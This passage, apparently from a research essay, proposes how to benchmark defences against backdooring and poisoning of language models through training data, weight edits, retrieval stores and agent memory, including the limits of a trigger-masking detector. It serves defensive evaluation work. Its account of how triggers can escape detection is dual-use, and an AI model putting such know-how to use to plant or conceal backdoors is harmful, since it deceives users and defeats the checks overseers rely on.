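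ToxScreen nearly provides the matched clean controls that a benchmark needs. Its poisoned models train on a mixture of triggered examples with the attacker's answers, the same requests without the trigger, and ordinary instructions. The clean controls train on the same mixture without the triggered examples, so at the usual poison rate of 10% they have a tenth fewer examples, and a detector might pick up that difference. Replacing the triggered examples with ordinary ones in the controls would remove it. Another useful control would train on the trigger text with normal answers, to show whether a scanner reacts to a backdoor or just to a familiar phrase.

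The benchmark would also need enough clean controls to estimate false-alarm rates. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests detectors at six poison rates from 1% to 50%, a much wider range than most studies use, but it has only five clean controls for each of four base models. A detector that raised no false alarms on any of these 20 controls could still have an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

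The benchmark should include recent models. Much of the evidence on backdoor defences comes from Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, and results don't always carry over to newer models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that weight-editing attacks lost much of their effect on modern open models. Earlier work had found that in larger models, backdoors planted in one language transferred almost perfectly to others, but they didn't transfer at all in the models this study tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters.

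Organisers have to check that each attack works on each new model before they test any defence. They should keep one or two older models in the benchmark so that new results can be compared with published ones.

The same study found that even harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training. This is another reason for matched controls, because a tester who compared a poisoned model only with the original might blame the poison for damage that harmless fine-tuning would also have caused.

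### Can one score rank the defences?

Suppose that a benchmark covers four types of attack, and that two defences leave these success rates:

| Defence | Poisoned data | Edited weights | Poisoned retrieval | Poisoned memory | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 27.5% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A has the better average, but an attacker who knows about A and can reach the agent's memory will attack through the memory and almost always succeed. B is much safer against such an attacker because its worst case is better.

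The average also depends on how many tests of each type the organisers happen to include. If they added a second memory attack with the same results, A's average would rise to 41% while B's stayed at 30%. More generally, if a share $w$ of real attacks goes through memory, A's expected success rate is

$$5(1-w)+95w=5+90w\text{ per cent},$$

which is below 30% only if $w$ is less than about 28%. Equal weights put $w$ at 25%, just under that limit, although nobody chose this figure by studying real attackers.

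The worst-case ASR ignores all but one attack, which may not apply to a particular user. A company whose chatbot has no memory, for example, would be right to choose A. The worst-case ASR also tends to be too high, because the largest of several noisy results is partly due to chance. If the true ASR is 30% on all four attack types and the tester uses 100 prompts for each, the highest measured rate will be about 35% on average.

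A benchmark should therefore publish each rate separately and let users apply their own weights. If it needs a headline figure, the worst case among the attacks that can reach a given kind of system is safer than an average over all of them. It should also report utility and cost separately, since a company may have a firm limit on either. One defence is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

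Ranking defences is even harder when they act at different stages. A data filter can't stop attacks that edit the weights or poison the retrieval store. Suppose a filter leaves an ASR of 10% on two kinds of training-data attack, while weight editing and retrieval poisoning succeed 90% of the time with or without it. Its average ASR is 10% if the organisers leave out the attacks it can't affect, and 50% if they include them. Both averages are correct, but neither shows whether the filter is better than an output checker.

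Chen and colleagues compare defences across stages and say output guardrails reduce attack success rates particularly strongly. But they matched guardrails with jailbreaks and data cleaning with poisoning, and they warn that the underlying studies are too different for a ranking. It makes more sense to rank defences only within the same stage and level of access, and to compare complete systems across stages.

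### Testing defences together

A complete system will usually have several defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found in experiments that defences from one phase of fine-tuning rarely generalised to attacks from another. Chen and colleagues also recommend layered defences, but say that nobody yet has good figures on how much each extra layer contributes.

It isn't possible to calculate this from separate tests. Suppose that two filters each miss 20% of poisoned texts. If their misses are independent, together they miss

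$$0.2\times0.2=4\%.$$

If both filters look for odd wording, they may miss exactly the same texts, so the second adds no protection. Using two filters also removes more harmless texts. If each wrongly removes 5% of them, independently of the other, the pair removes almost 10%.

Defences can also interfere with each other. Rewriting the training data might remove the unusual words that a later filter relies on. A retrieval filter that deletes genuine documents could leave an output checker with nothing to compare an answer against.

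Four layers can be combined in 16 ways. Instead of testing them all, the company can test the system with no defences, with all four, and with each one removed in turn, which takes six runs. If removing a layer makes no difference to security, the company may be able to save its cost. But it should remove only one at a time, because two layers may block the same attacks, and removing both would let those attacks through.

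### Do the attacks share one mechanism?

If different attacks worked in the same way, a benchmark could test fewer of them. Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) argue in *UniGuardian* that prompt injections, backdoors and adversarial attacks (by which they mean small changes to a prompt that cause errors) all work through a trigger, their term for something in the prompt that steers the model.

Their detector hides a few randomly chosen words of a prompt behind a mask, then repeats this with other words. Each time, it measures how much the masking changes the model's scores for the tokens of its original answer. If $L_{b,j}$ stands for the scores at token $j$ with the full prompt, and $L_{i,j}$ for those with masked version $i$, the change over $k$ tokens is

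$$S_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\sigma(L_{i,j})-\sigma(L_{b,j})\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ converts each score to a number between 0 and 1. The detector then looks for a masked version with a much larger change than the others, which suggests that the mask has hidden part of a trigger. It needs no training, but it does need access to the model's internal scores.

Lin and colleagues report good results but acknowledge several limits. Masking part of a trigger may not disable it, especially if the trigger is repeated or spread through the prompt. Masking an essential word in a harmless prompt can also change the answer a lot. Masking would probably also fail against a trigger based on prompt length, because it replaces words instead of deleting them, so the prompt's length barely changes.

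The shared mechanism also covers only triggers that are active in the prompt. If a model has learned a wrong drug dose, an ordinary question about that drug contains no trigger to hide. Retrieved documents are part of the prompt, but hiding a document's key words could change the answer whether the document is true or false.

Other studies also support testing for each attack separately. CROW worked against forced refusal but not jailbreaking, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted prompt injection in AgentLAB but not memory poisoning. Hughes and colleagues conclude from their analysis of model weights that backdoors and jailbreaks work through different mechanisms. UniGuardian may still be useful against several attacks, but a good result on one can't replace tests on the others.

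The organisers could still save some work where attacks within a group are similar. Iwahana and colleagues found that triggers of the same type changed a model's internal state in nearly the same direction. If two attacks gave almost identical results across many defences, they could keep one in the regular test and run the other only occasionally.

### What full coverage would cost

Suppose that the organisers fill all 24 cells of the grid with two attacks each, on four models, with three repeats. That makes

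$$24\times2\times4\times3=576$$

attacked systems. With 1,200 prompts each, run with and without the attacker's trigger or planted text, every defence would have to handle about 1.4 million answers. Testing all pairs of ten defences would multiply the work by 4.5 compared with testing the ten separately. This is an upper estimate, because many defences apply to only a few rows of the grid, but it is still too much for a small research group.

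A core test could use one attack for each of the six entry points, on two models with three repeats. This gives 36 systems and about 86,000 answers per defence. Developers could run the core test regularly, and the organisers could run the full grid once a year on the defences that did best. The organisers should change the core test's attacks each year.

The smaller test would miss some failures. With one attack per entry point, it might include a retrieval attack that makes the system refuse questions but leave out one that plants false answers. In RAG Security Bench, InstructRAG did very well against the first kind and much less well against the second. A defence that passes the core test should therefore get a result only for the cells the test covered, with the others marked as untested.

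If money is short, the organisers should first fund what existing benchmarks lack: tests of filters on pretraining data, of false claims learned in training, and of agents built on compromised checkpoints. The pretraining runs would be expensive, but the models could be reused. A model pretrained on planted false claims could be used in a test of factual answers, a test of retrieval with correct documents, and a test of an agent that acts on the claims it learned.
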